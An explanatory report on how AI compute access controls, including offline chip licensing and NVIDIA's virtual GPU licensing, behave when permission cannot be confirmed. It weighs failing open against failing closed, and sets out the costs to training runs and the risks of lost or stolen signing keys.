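# Continue or suspend: what AI compute access controls do when permission is uncertain

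## What a compute access control does when it cannot tell

A compute access control is a mechanism or rule that determines whether a user may run a computation on given chips or services. Here, the chips are AI chips, which are data-centre processors mostly descended from the graphics processor (GPU). They do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Operators connect thousands of them into clusters that work as one machine, and many rent these out as cloud services, so a customer can use ten thousand chips without owning any. During training, a cluster processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts a model's internal numbers, which can take months. During deployment, copies of the finished model answer people's requests.

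Governments want a say in who does this work, and chips are the input to AI that they can most easily control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Sellers can refuse to supply chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Big clusters are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power, and the amount of computation is easy to measure. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip production. They also warn that control over chips can threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and the paper's nineteen contributors differ a good deal over which controls they would want.

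Companies have simpler motives. Cloud providers want to be paid and to keep fraudsters off their machines, and software makers want their customers to hold licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty compute access controls for readiness. It finds that cloud providers can already suspend accounts, and widely do, and that export controls (legal limits on selling chips to certain countries) are in force. Chips that slow down or halt when a digital licence runs out still need research. Each of these controls has an authoriser, the party whose permission it requires, which may be a chip maker, a cloud provider, a regulator or a group of states.

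### One check, from request to enforcement

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from an industry standards body, divides a permission check in ordinary office computing into parts that fit a cluster just as well. Suppose a company wants to start a training run on 8,000 rented chips. Its request goes to an enforcement point, which can start or block the job. The enforcement point passes the request to a decision point, which holds the rules. To apply them, the decision point needs to know who the customer is, where the chips are, today's date and the date on the licence. It then returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (it could not reach a result).

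The enforcement point must let the job run after a Permit and block it after a Deny. For the other two answers, the draft calls the behaviour of a basic enforcement point "undefined". Somebody therefore has to choose a default, which is what the control does when it cannot establish whether permission exists.

A check can fail to return an answer in four ways, and these failures differ in how long they last. In the simplest case, the channel is down and no reply arrives, for example because the licence server has crashed or someone is flooding the network. Such outages usually end within hours.

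Missing or stale evidence can last much longer. A customer may have registered under a name that nobody has verified, or the latest reading of a chip's location may be a month old. Under the OASIS draft, a rule writer can mark a piece of evidence as required, so that its absence produces Indeterminate. This setting is off by default, in which case a missing item counts as an empty list and the evaluation continues. If a rule refuses customers from certain countries and a customer's country is missing, the rule finds no match and does not refuse the customer, and nobody learns that the country was unknown.

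Sometimes the rule itself is unclear, and more evidence does not help. Its author may never have thought of this kind of chip or may have written it wrong, or the law behind it may have two plausible readings.

The authorisers may also disagree, or one of them may not respond. OASIS offers several procedures for combining conflicting rules, including one in which a single Deny decides the outcome and another in which a single Permit does. These work well inside a company, where somebody has the authority to pick the procedure. Several proposals would require a group of states, whose disputes can last for years, to approve each large training run. Ansari notes that nobody has settled what happens in that case when a signatory does not respond.

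### Open, closed and in between

When a compute access control cannot tell whether a computation is permitted, it can either let the computation continue or suspend it. An electric door lock in a power cut similarly either opens or stays shut, without any information about the person at the door. A lock that needs current to stay shut will open, or "fail open", and can let in a burglar. The equivalent error in computing is a missed violation, in which a computation continues although it was not permitted. A lock that needs current to release will stay shut, or "fail closed", and can keep out a tenant with a valid key card. This corresponds to a false suspension, in which the control stops a permitted computation.

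When a compute access control suspends a suspect user, it may also stop workloads or users that were never in question. This harm is a collateral effect. How far it spreads depends on the unit of suspension, the smallest group of chips, accounts or users that the control can stop without stopping others.

(The vocabulary is a trap. Engineers at Google, in their handbook on secure and reliable systems, pair failing open with "safe" and failing closed with "secure". The security tradition uses "fail-safe" for the refusal. "Open" and "closed" have the advantage that everybody means the same thing by them.)

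In the handbook's example, the list of who may use a system fails to load. A system built for reliability then defaults to "allow all", while one built for security defaults to "deny all". Intermediate options include a grace period, during which the last known permission still counts after a check fails, and throttling, which reduces a chip's speed or functions instead of stopping it. Designers can also combine them, for example with a week of grace, then reduced speed, then a stop. A grace period that ends in a stop is a delayed form of failing closed, and its length determines how long an outage can last before users lose access.

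A control's channel usually fails by accident, but an attacker can also break it deliberately. Anyone who wants to get past the control has a reason to do this if it always fails open, as does anyone who wants to hurt its legitimate users if it always fails closed. Google's engineers worry about the second case when they warn against letting outside signals, which an attacker might fake, push an entire fleet of servers into an outage. They also want a limit on how much an automatic response may change before a human has to approve more.

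### The rule of 1975, and why operators break it

Computer security has long favored denying access unless a rule explicitly grants it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this as one of eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

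Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default mostly because of how mistakes come to light. If a programmer makes an error in a mechanism that grants permission, it will probably refuse somebody who should get in, and that person will complain. If the error is in a mechanism that lists whom to keep out, the wrong person gets in and has no reason to mention it. The designers of any large system will also overlook some of what is in it, and wrongly refusing access to those things is less dangerous than wrongly granting it. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. It's a good example, partly because the rule depends on which way a person is going.

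Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that every access should be checked. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. A grace period relies on such a remembered result.

Service operators often let requests through when they can't check permission, mostly because refusing them would cause too much downtime. Suppose a service needs a fresh answer from a permission server for every request, and that server works 99.9% of the time. If the service fails closed, it will be down for nearly nine hours a year even if everything else works. Almost everyone it turns away in those hours will have had permission.

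Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. Its *Code Orange* (2025) records that the network had significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and that on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The November outage began with a faulty data file for a system that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, and the failure of this side feature also disrupted traffic. Cloudflare then decided that it had applied "hard-fail logic" in the wrong places. By spring 2026 it had changed its systems to keep using the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale", and if there is none, to fail open or closed depending on the case. For the bot scores it chose open, so visitors get through without a score.

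Failing open is the right call for bot scores, because a few unscored bots on a shop's website do little harm. It is not automatically right for AI chips, where the violation may be the very thing the control exists to prevent. Google's engineers want an organisation to decide on the minimum security it will not trade away before it looks for reliability. The harm also depends on how long the control fails open. A forbidden training run that needs three months gets about a thousandth of its work done in a two-hour outage, but it could finish if the control fails open for the length of a diplomatic dispute.

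### Refusing new work and stopping running work

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, objects that the 1975 rule rests on an unstated assumption that people use computers to get at information. If that is all a computer does, refusing a request leaves the user where she was and does no harm. But when software runs physical things, a refusal can leave nobody in control of them. He cites a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection when attackers flooded the network. The heating shut down because its controllers kept restarting to try to reconnect, not because the attack turned it off directly. Restoring it took a week in freezing weather and a manual disconnection.

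With AI compute, the objection applies to some suspensions and hardly at all to others. Stopping a training run halfway takes away something the company already had, while blocking a new run when the licence server is down only delays the work. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the problem in the case of a user who has a file open when its owner withdraws permission. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. A control can therefore have two defaults, refusing new jobs and letting running ones continue. This works for training, where a job has a clear beginning, but badly for a deployed model, where every question from a user is new work and refusing it amounts to switching the service off.

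### Checkpoints, and how one chip stops a cluster

How much work a sudden stop destroys depends on how the job is organised. In each step of training, every chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results, and all apply the same correction to the model. In synchronous training, the usual kind, no chip moves on until all have finished. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that when one participant stops, its peers cannot complete the step, and the whole job has to resume from a state they all share. That state is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else the run needs to continue.

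The work lost in an abrupt stop is the number of steps since the last checkpoint times the length of a step (*PHOENIX*, 2026). For a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of about 20 seconds and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An abrupt stop there loses 33 minutes of work at worst, and about 17 on average if it comes at a random moment. Thirty minutes is also a typical interval between checkpoints elsewhere, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Operators do not save more often because checkpoints are very large and copying them out of the chips' memory interrupts the computation.

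The run then has to restart, which took up to ten minutes at this scale at Meta, where most of Salpekar's colleagues work. The system has to find a replacement for the failed chip and rebuild the connections among all the others, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart is also slow. Salpekar and colleagues expect some chip or server to fail every 18 minutes, so with ten-minute restarts a fully synchronous run would compute only 44% of the time, even before subtracting the time spent repeating lost work.

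Large training runs already stop unexpectedly about eighty times a day, and a control that wrongly suspended a single chip would add one more stop. Losing many chips at once is harder to recover from. Operators keep a few spare chips to replace broken ones, but if a permission server goes down and the control fails closed, the spares lose their permission at the same moment as the chips they should replace. Throttling isn't necessarily gentler. In a synchronous run, all the chips wait for the last one to join the exchange, so slowing one chip slows the entire run.

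Salpekar and colleagues' system contains such failures by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of thousands of GPUs, with a full copy of the model in each group. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline. The stall falls from ten minutes to three, and useful time rises to 80%. A cluster built this way would also lose much less to a false suspension, though suspending one chip would still idle thousands.

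Advance notice helps even more than clever recovery. If an operator knows an hour ahead that permission will lapse, it can save a checkpoint and stop a training run cleanly, losing only the time its chips are idle. Checkpoints don't offer the same protection for a deployed model, because users who send questions during the suspension still get no answer.

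## Chips that stop unless they hold a fresh licence

Some researchers want to build the permission check into the chip itself. The chip would do a set amount of computation and then stop unless its owner had obtained a new digital licence, a short message that the authoriser signs cryptographically. The chip can verify the signature without a live connection, so the scheme is called "offline licensing". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The first use it proposed was export control, since a smuggled chip would stop working if nobody renewed its licence.

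Simple versions are already on the market, such as Intel processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). For AI chips that have to withstand a determined owner, Ansari lists off-switches among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still describes the CNAS scheme as a proposal. The evidence on how licensed chips would behave therefore consists of published designs and calculations.

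### Why silence has to mean stop

Letting all chips run and sending an "off" command to any that end up in the wrong hands would be less reliable than requiring fresh licences. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send such a command to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and off the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a second processor to supervise the AI chip, concludes that withholding licences is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block any signal to stop.

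Under licensing, a chip needs a message to keep running rather than one to stop. The owner can't forge that message, and blocking it only stops their own chip. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

The problem is that the chip responds in the same way to a refusal, a crashed server and a cut cable. In each case no new licence arrives, and the chip halts once it has used up its last one. Whatever remains of that licence serves as the grace period.

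### From power-on to halt

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. It also stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. While the allowance is zero, the block prevents that part of the work.

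The block first generates a random number that it will use only once (a "nonce"). The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key that it keeps secret. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and when the allowance reaches zero the block halts the logic it controls. An owner who wants to avoid a gap has to obtain the next licence before then.

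The one-time number prevents an owner from feeding the same licence to the chip again and again. Petrie checks in a footnote that the numbers won't repeat by accident, assuming a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of use. That makes 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25. (The footnote has 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total fits 10,000.)

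A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them to check signatures. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that Petrie uses for comparison, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of its area. He wants that many because anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. He wants the design to resist a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and more than 10,000 chips to unlock. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks the chips openly.

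*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no new hardware. It puts the check in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads before anything else. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and the number of clock cycles, or basic time steps, that the chip may run. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for a licence containing its identity, with a genuine signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number and starts counting down the cycles. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computation.

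Petrie estimated in 2024 that chip makers could add this licence check through a firmware update within a year, since the H100's documentation suggests the chip already has the necessary security features. The firmware version is easier to defeat for somebody with physical access and good equipment, and Petrie presents it as a stopgap until chips with better protection arrive.

The embedded design counts operations rather than time, so a chip working at a tenth of its capacity makes a one-day allowance last ten days. An authoriser that stops issuing licences knows how much computation the chips can still do, but not when they will stop. That is good enough for a forbidden training run, because a run needs a certain amount of computation however slowly it goes. It is less good for shutting down a deployed model quickly, since lightly used chips could keep running it for weeks.

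### How long a licence should last

Suppose chips work at full speed and each licence allows L days of work. Owners renew only when the allowance reaches zero, and the expiry times are evenly staggered. When the authoriser's service goes down, the chips have anywhere from zero to L days left. An outage of length T stops the chips with less than T remaining, a share T/L of the total, even though they all had permission. A 12-hour outage stops half of all chips on one-day licences and 7% of those on seven-day licences.

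Earlier renewal removes most of this harm. Suppose chips renew whenever their allowance falls to L/2, and each licence adds L/2, so they never hold more than L. Each chip then has at least L/2 left when an outage starts, and none stops until T exceeds L/2. After that, the share of stopped chips is 2T/L − 1. With a one-day allowance, a 12-hour outage stops no chips and an 18-hour outage stops half of them. Petrie's two licences a day would fit this arrangement.

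A chip whose owner has lost permission also keeps running until its licence expires. This can take as long as L, the full lifetime of a licence, however the owner schedules renewals. Renewing halfway through each licence instead of at expiry raises the average from half of L to three quarters of L, and doubles the number of licences the authoriser has to sign.

| Largest allowance (L) | Lawful chips that a 12-hour outage stops, renewing at expiry | Longest outage that stops no lawful chip, renewing at half | Longest run-on after a cut-off | Share of a 90-day training run done in that time |
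|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 12 hours | 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% | 3.5 days | 7 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 2% | 15 days | 30 days | 33% |

Seven-day licences, renewed early, would keep chips running through nearly any technical failure, and a company could finish less than a tenth of a three-month run after being cut off. But the last column counts from the day of the cut-off, and a company already 80 days into its run would get seven of the ten days it still needed. A regulator that cares about the final stretch of training needs shorter licences or an earlier decision.

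The run-on applies to a cluster that stays switched on, for example because its owner broke the rules or a hostile government took over the building. If thieves unplug a chip with the embedded design, its allowance is zero when they plug it in again. With the firmware design, they also get any unused licences in the chip's memory.

The share of stopped chips understates the damage to a training run, since one missing chip halts the rest. If 10,000 chips in one run hold one-day licences with evenly staggered expiry times, a licence expires about every nine seconds. If each chip renews its licence at expiry, an outage would stop the run almost at once, while most of its chips still had hours left. It would be better for all the licences in a run to expire together. The same 12-hour outage would then stop only half of the runs. An operator who tracks the allowance would also know hours ahead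 when the run will halt and could save a checkpoint.

The hardware may set a minimum licence length. The firmware design has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite. The safest candidate is a set of microscopic fuses, each of which the chip can burn only once. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 to spare needs licences of at least 18 days to last five years. The embedded design avoids this limit by using random numbers. One variant without them needs about 2,000 fuses for daily licences over five years, but a new chip can include those from the start.

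Short licences also put a heavy load on the authoriser. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, each block renewed twice a day, need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. An outage affects everybody, and when the service returns, all the overdue requests arrive together.

### Restarting during an outage

Under the embedded design's rules, a chip that restarts while the authoriser is unreachable cannot run at all. Power-on sets its allowance to zero, even if it had six days left, so longer licences do not prevent this.

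At the failure rate Salpekar and colleagues expect for their cluster, 40 failures would occur during a 12-hour outage of the authoriser, and every machine that needed a reboot would stay down until the authoriser came back. Spare chips can fill the gaps if the operator has switched them on and licensed them beforehand. An idle spare uses none of its allowance, which is an advantage over a system in which each job needs fresh approval from a server. A general power cut would be much worse, because if a storm takes out a data centre's electricity and network connection, the whole cluster stays locked after the power returns.

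The firmware design handles this better because a chip can store several licences and use the next one when it restarts. But it loses the rest of the licence in use, so a chip that reboots on the second day of a week-long licence loses five days of permitted use.

Petrie worries that owners could also save up licences to carry on if regulators halt approvals. He suggests that a regulator should require proof, signed by the chip, that the chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. This caps the stock for everybody, so lawful owners have less to fall back on in a long outage. I can't see a way to set the size of the stock that helps only lawful owners, since the chip has the same information in an outage as it does when regulators halt approvals.

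### One false stop in 100,000

A licensing mechanism can also stop a chip by mistake when the authoriser is working normally, for instance because a block is defective or a licence is lost in transit. Suppose this happens to one chip in 100,000 on any given day. The owner of a single chip would probably never see it. For a training run on 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one of them stops on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 9.5%. For 100,000 chips, it is 63%.

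Ordinary breakdowns are far more common than licence failures. If the failure rate of Salpekar and colleagues' cluster is scaled down in proportion, 10,000 chips would have about eight breakdowns a day, and the licences would add one failure every ten days. Licence failures would have to be eighty times as frequent, affecting 8 chips in 10,000 per day, to cause as many stops.

Each block must be far more reliable than the chip as a whole, however. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and a fault in any one of them spoils its results, a fault rate of 1 in 100,000 per chip per day requires a rate of 1 in a billion per block. Petrie concedes that flaws in the blocks could stop lawful use, but he expects chip makers to keep the risk down with the methods they already use to test the many ready-made circuits in their designs.

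The 9.5% figure also assumes that chips fail independently. If the same average rate came entirely from errors that suspend a whole cluster, such as a clerk striking the wrong company off a list, a given cluster would suffer one about every 270 years. But it would lose all its chips at once and could not restart until somebody corrected the list. Licensing probably produces both kinds of error, and an average rate per chip is a poor guide to cluster-wide errors.

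Tamper protection makes mistakes more damaging. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that respond to a break-in by deleting the key the chip needs to start, or by physically destroying the chip. They warn that even rare false alarms would add up in a cluster of thousands. If each chip had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about 36 a year, and with a destructive response each would ruin an expensive chip.

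### Lost contact and lost keys

Petrie proposes two remedies for a broken connection. Licences should last long enough, for example several days, for people to restore contact by another route. The authoriser should also plan alternative routes in advance, such as satellite links or a storage device carried by hand.

Delivering licences by hand could be useful because some AI companies want to keep their most valuable clusters off the internet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, lists as an advantage of offline licensing that licences can reach such clusters on physical media. A firmware licence only has to travel one way, because it names a chip whose identity the regulator already has on file, so the regulator can write it ahead of time. The embedded design needs a round trip, with random numbers going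 out and licences coming back. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips, which fits on a memory stick. But the data has to leave a building whose owners may have cut the connection to keep data in, and he expects them to worry that secrets will leave with it.

Losing the authoriser's private key is more serious. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. The public key is built into the wiring of each block and cannot be replaced, so all the chips would fail closed within one licence length. He proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different parts of the world, holding keys in certified tamper-resistant devices and guarding the buildings.

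Theft of the key would instead make the control fail open, because the thief could sign unlimited licences, possibly without anyone noticing. Backups make theft more likely because each copy could be stolen. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign licences, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the effect of any one theft or loss.

If m of n key holders must sign each licence, a thief has to compromise m of them, while an attacker who wants to stop all licences has to disable n − m + 1. With five holders and three required signatures, either attack needs three. If all five must sign, theft becomes very hard, but losing a single key stops every chip. Petrie mentions two thirds of the approved regulators as a possible rule. With nine regulators, that means six signatures, so all licences would be blocked if four keys were lost or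 four regulators declined to sign.

The firmware design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so if the regulator's key is lost, the chip maker can issue new firmware with a new public key. This also means that anyone who steals the chip maker's signing key, or bribes an employee who can use it, could write firmware without the licence check. The embedded design prevents that attack, but the chip maker cannot replace a lost key.

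### Who else could use the switch

A mechanism that can disable chips all over the world is an attractive target for attackers. Security researchers raised the same concern about household electricity before they raised it about AI. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Anderson and Fuloria looked at the smart meters that utilities were starting to install by the hundred million. Each meter had a remote off switch for customers who did not pay. In their worst case, an attacker takes over the control centre, orders every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' keys so that the utility cannot turn them back on. They named hostile states, terrorists, extortionists and disgruntled former employees as possible attackers.

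The comparison is not exact. A meter keeps supplying power until it receives an order, so an attacker has to get hold of a key or the control centre. Licensed chips stop when they receive no new licence, so an attacker could shut them down without stealing anything, by keeping the authoriser's service offline for longer than the licences last. But while meters can all be switched off at once, chips on staggered 30-day licences, renewed at expiry, would stop at a rate of about 3% a day, and the authoriser would know about the attack from its first hour.

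Anderson and Fuloria suggest that meters warn customers, perhaps fourteen days ahead, before a switch to prepayment takes effect, so that an attack through that route would be noticed in time. A long licence gives chip owners similar time to notice an attack. They also suggest splitting control among several parties and keeping a backup key offline in a vault. Petrie's shared signatures would split control of licensed chips, but a backup key works only if the manufacturer builds its public key into the chips from the start. Their other proposal is equipment that can process only a few thousand changes of control a day. That would do little for licensed chips, because an attacker can stop them by preventing licence renewals, without sending any commands.

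Their last idea, a local override, is the hardest to transfer. Some prepayment meters have a reserve that the customer can release with a red button. Anderson and Fuloria reject a general emergency "on" switch even for electricity, since criminals would use it to avoid paying. On an AI chip, such a switch would undo the control entirely. A limited reserve remains possible, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a related idea, a basic set of safe actions that the device always allows, even without a licence. The same proposal also considers requiring licences only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. An attack on the authoriser would then block new runs of that size without affecting hospitals and shops that use finished models. The device would have to recognise a very large training run, which is much harder than counting operations.

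Defenders of on-chip controls answer part of the objection by pointing out how little a licence does. CNAS says the scheme needs no secret monitoring and no "back door" (a hidden way into the chip). The authoriser can withhold a signature, but it cannot access the owner's data or tell the chip what to compute. Petrie adds that with public-key signatures the chip contains no secret worth extracting. This is a good answer to people who fear spying. O'Gara and colleagues recall that worries about privacy and leaks helped defeat the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s and which would have let its agencies listen in on encrypted calls.

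Requiring a fresh licence does not address the fear of being switched off. O'Gara and colleagues accept that a central power to restrict chips could tempt the government that holds it to misuse it, and could attract attackers who want to disrupt legitimate work. They recommend applying such mechanisms only to the highest-risk hardware, which excludes gaming chips and nearly all other processors. They also want legal limits on officials, court review, and a rule that chips reject any change to the mechanism unless several countries have agreed to it. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states will not accept chips that a foreign authority can turn off. He notes that proposals to require several jurisdictions to consent before a shutdown exist only as concepts.

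One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop lawful work. His design tries to meet this goal against thieves, saboteurs and faulty circuits. Its only protection against the authoriser itself is the number of parties who must sign, and the paper does not cover how those parties decide.

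## NVIDIA's virtual GPU licences: slowing down in steps

NVIDIA already runs a licence check on some of its data-centre chips, and a machine that fails the check slows down instead of halting. The check is part of NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which divides one physical chip among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share a server) so that each appears to have its own GPU. Companies buy licences to use virtual GPUs for remote desktops, engineers' workstations and AI.

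### The first 24 hours without a licence

A virtual GPU starts at full capability whether or not its machine has a licence. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, if the machine still has no licence 20 minutes after booting, the software caps the frame rate at 15 per second, which makes a desktop visibly jerky. It also slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for general computation on its chips, though NVIDIA gives no figure for the slowdown. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA calls fail. The software also limits how much of the GPU's resources the machine can claim, so some applications stop working properly. Getting a licence restores full capability at any point, although programs that started during the slowdown may need a restart.

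NVIDIA's newer client guide keeps the 20-minute and 24-hour marks, but both guides are about graphics products, and the rule for AI work is now stricter. *Licensing*, NVIDIA's current documentation for virtual GPUs that do AI computing, describes only one step. After 20 minutes without a licence, computing performance falls to "an idle level" and stays there until the machine gets a licence. This comes close to failing closed after a 20-minute grace period.

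### Borrowing from a pool

A customer buys a number of licences, and a licence server lends them out from a shared pool. A virtual machine borrows one when it boots and returns it when it shuts down. Each loan lasts one day unless the customer sets another period, from ten minutes to seven days. The machine has to renew the loan before it runs out.

Either NVIDIA hosts the server in the cloud or the customer runs it on its own premises. NVIDIA lets customers link up to nine of their own servers, so that another takes over if one fails. A machine with no network connection can use a licence file stored locally.

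If a machine can't get a licence, it keeps trying. In a sample log in the client guide, a machine boots while its server is unreachable, fails to connect six times in just over a minute, and then succeeds. Nobody using it would notice, because the machine runs at full speed for 20 minutes without a licence. In another sample, the server refuses the request because other machines have borrowed all the licences, and the machine retries about every 100 seconds. The log shows whether the server was unreachable or refused the request, a difference that Petrie's licensed chips can't detect. The same countdown to the slowdown runs in both cases.

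A machine that already holds a licence can lose contact with the server for up to a day, according to the client guide, before it warns the user that the licence has expired. For AI work, NVIDIA now gives seven days by default with its cloud server, after which the slowdown begins. (The sample status report on the same page shows a licence that expires the next day, so operators should check what their own machines do.)

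A machine that boots during an outage gets only the 20 minutes. A lawful operator can therefore lose days of grace by restarting, much as a restart wipes out the allowance in Petrie's embedded design. Suppose the licence server is down for 12 hours, and every virtual machine in a cluster has a newly renewed seven-day loan. The machines that stay up are unaffected. Any that reboot drop to idle 20 minutes later, and if they belong to a synchronous training run, they hold up all the other machines in it.

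### How the default changed

In November 2016, NVIDIA sold its virtual GPU product under the name GRID. NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing* (2016) describes a system that failed open, meaning virtual GPUs ran at full capability without a licence. Windows users saw a warning each time their machine failed to get one.

By contrast, NVIDIA's guide to release 5 describes machines that ran at reduced capability from boot until a licence arrived, with 3 frames per second, a low screen resolution and no CUDA. If the server was slow to respond, a paying customer got a nearly unusable desktop. The stepped system was in place by release 11, according to NVIDIA's guide to that release. NVIDIA probably made the change because the 20 minutes at full speed keep short delays from affecting users as they did in release 5.

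| Version | Machine with no licence | How long a licensed machine can work without the server |
|---|---|---|
| GRID 4.1 (2016) | Full capability, with warnings on Windows | 7 days |
| Release 5 | 3 frames per second and no CUDA from boot | 7 days, cut to 1 day from release 5.2 |
| Release 16 | Full capability for 20 minutes, then slower, then CUDA fails at 24 hours | 1 day |
| Current rule for AI computing | Full capability for 20 minutes, then idle | 7 days by default with NVIDIA's cloud server |

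### What the steps buy

The steps give the operator time to repair a fault and a reason to do it. On Windows a pop-up shows that the licence is missing, and on Linux the log records it. A customer can turn the pop-ups off, but a desktop that runs at 15 frames per second is hard to overlook. NVIDIA tells administrators to check for a missing licence when users complain of slowness. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same benefit in refusing access by default, because the people a mistake hurts will report it. A slowdown prompts that report while users can still use the machine.

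An AI job has no frame rate, so a licensing slowdown is harder to recognise. The operator sees that each training step takes longer, which could have many causes, and has to check the log to find the right one.

Suppose an AI chip's authoriser will tolerate at most two days' worth of full-speed computation after a licence lapses. It could let the chip run at full speed for two days and then stop it, or allow one day at full speed followed by ten days at a tenth of the speed, which adds up to the same amount. In a five-day outage, a lawful user gets two days' work done under the first rule and 1.4 under the second. The second rule never allows more total work than the first, and matches it only at the end of the eleventh day, but it keeps the chip working for eleven days instead of two.

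This continuity could be valuable for a deployed model, since a tenth of the capacity can still answer the most urgent requests. A training run gains much less, because a saved checkpoint protects the work just as well as a slowed chip does. Most server outages end within hours, so it makes sense to allow full speed first and slow the chip only if the fault persists.

Slowing a chip can also preserve work that would be lost if the chip were cut off. When CUDA calls fail, as they do at the 24-hour mark, a running program crashes and loses whatever it has not saved. A program on an idling chip may still have its data in memory when the licence arrives. This doesn't always help large training runs, since training software often times out when a chip has not responded for some minutes.

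### Paying customers who lose speed

A machine can fail to get a licence even when the customer holds enough of them. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* lists causes such as firewalls, a licence of the wrong type for the virtual GPU, and licences borrowed on the last day of a subscription, which the machine then can't renew. Machines with driver release 18 or later cannot get a licence from a server running software version 3.3 or earlier. Updating the machines before the server could therefore start the 20-minute countdown across a whole fleet at once.

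One kind of false suspension is deliberate, and NVIDIA lists its status as "Not a bug". NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) explains that the system refuses a licence if the clocks of the machine and the server differ by more than ten minutes. The rule guards against problems caused by somebody turning a clock back. But a common cause of the mismatch is a computer that has failed to adjust for daylight saving time, and the customer then loses speed.

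A virtual machine returns its licence when it shuts down properly, but not when it loses power. NVIDIA warns that the licences of temporary machines can then stay on loan for seven days. If a testing lab has 100 licences and abruptly switches off 20 temporary machines a day, after five days all 100 licences will be on loan to machines that no longer exist, and new machines cannot get any. NVIDIA's remedy is to shorten the loan. With one-day loans, only about 20 licences would be missing at any time. But during an outage, the lab's other machines could then work without the licence server for only a day instead of a week.

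### Where only the contract applies

For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the licence agreement alone, with no software check. The client guide lists several, including ordinary office applications that run on a whole physical GPU, whether through a virtual machine or directly on the server. In these cases the machine never borrows a licence, but NVIDIA's status command still reports the product as licensed, so an inspector could not use the command to tell whether the user has a licence.

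For other uses, the software enforces only some of the required licences. A shared machine that streams applications to many people needs a licence for each simultaneous user, but the software enforces only one. Under release 11, a virtual machine with eight virtual GPUs for AI needed eight licences, but the software enforced one, and the other seven were required only by contract. According to the current documentation, the software enforces one licence for each virtual GPU.

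NVIDIA's product terms (2024) also let the company check use by emailing a customer, up to once a month, for a report of the software in use, the quantities and the dates, so that it can calculate fees. A customer that underreports risks a dispute with its main supplier, which may deter a bank or a hospital more than any slowdown would.

### Licensing a feature instead of the machine

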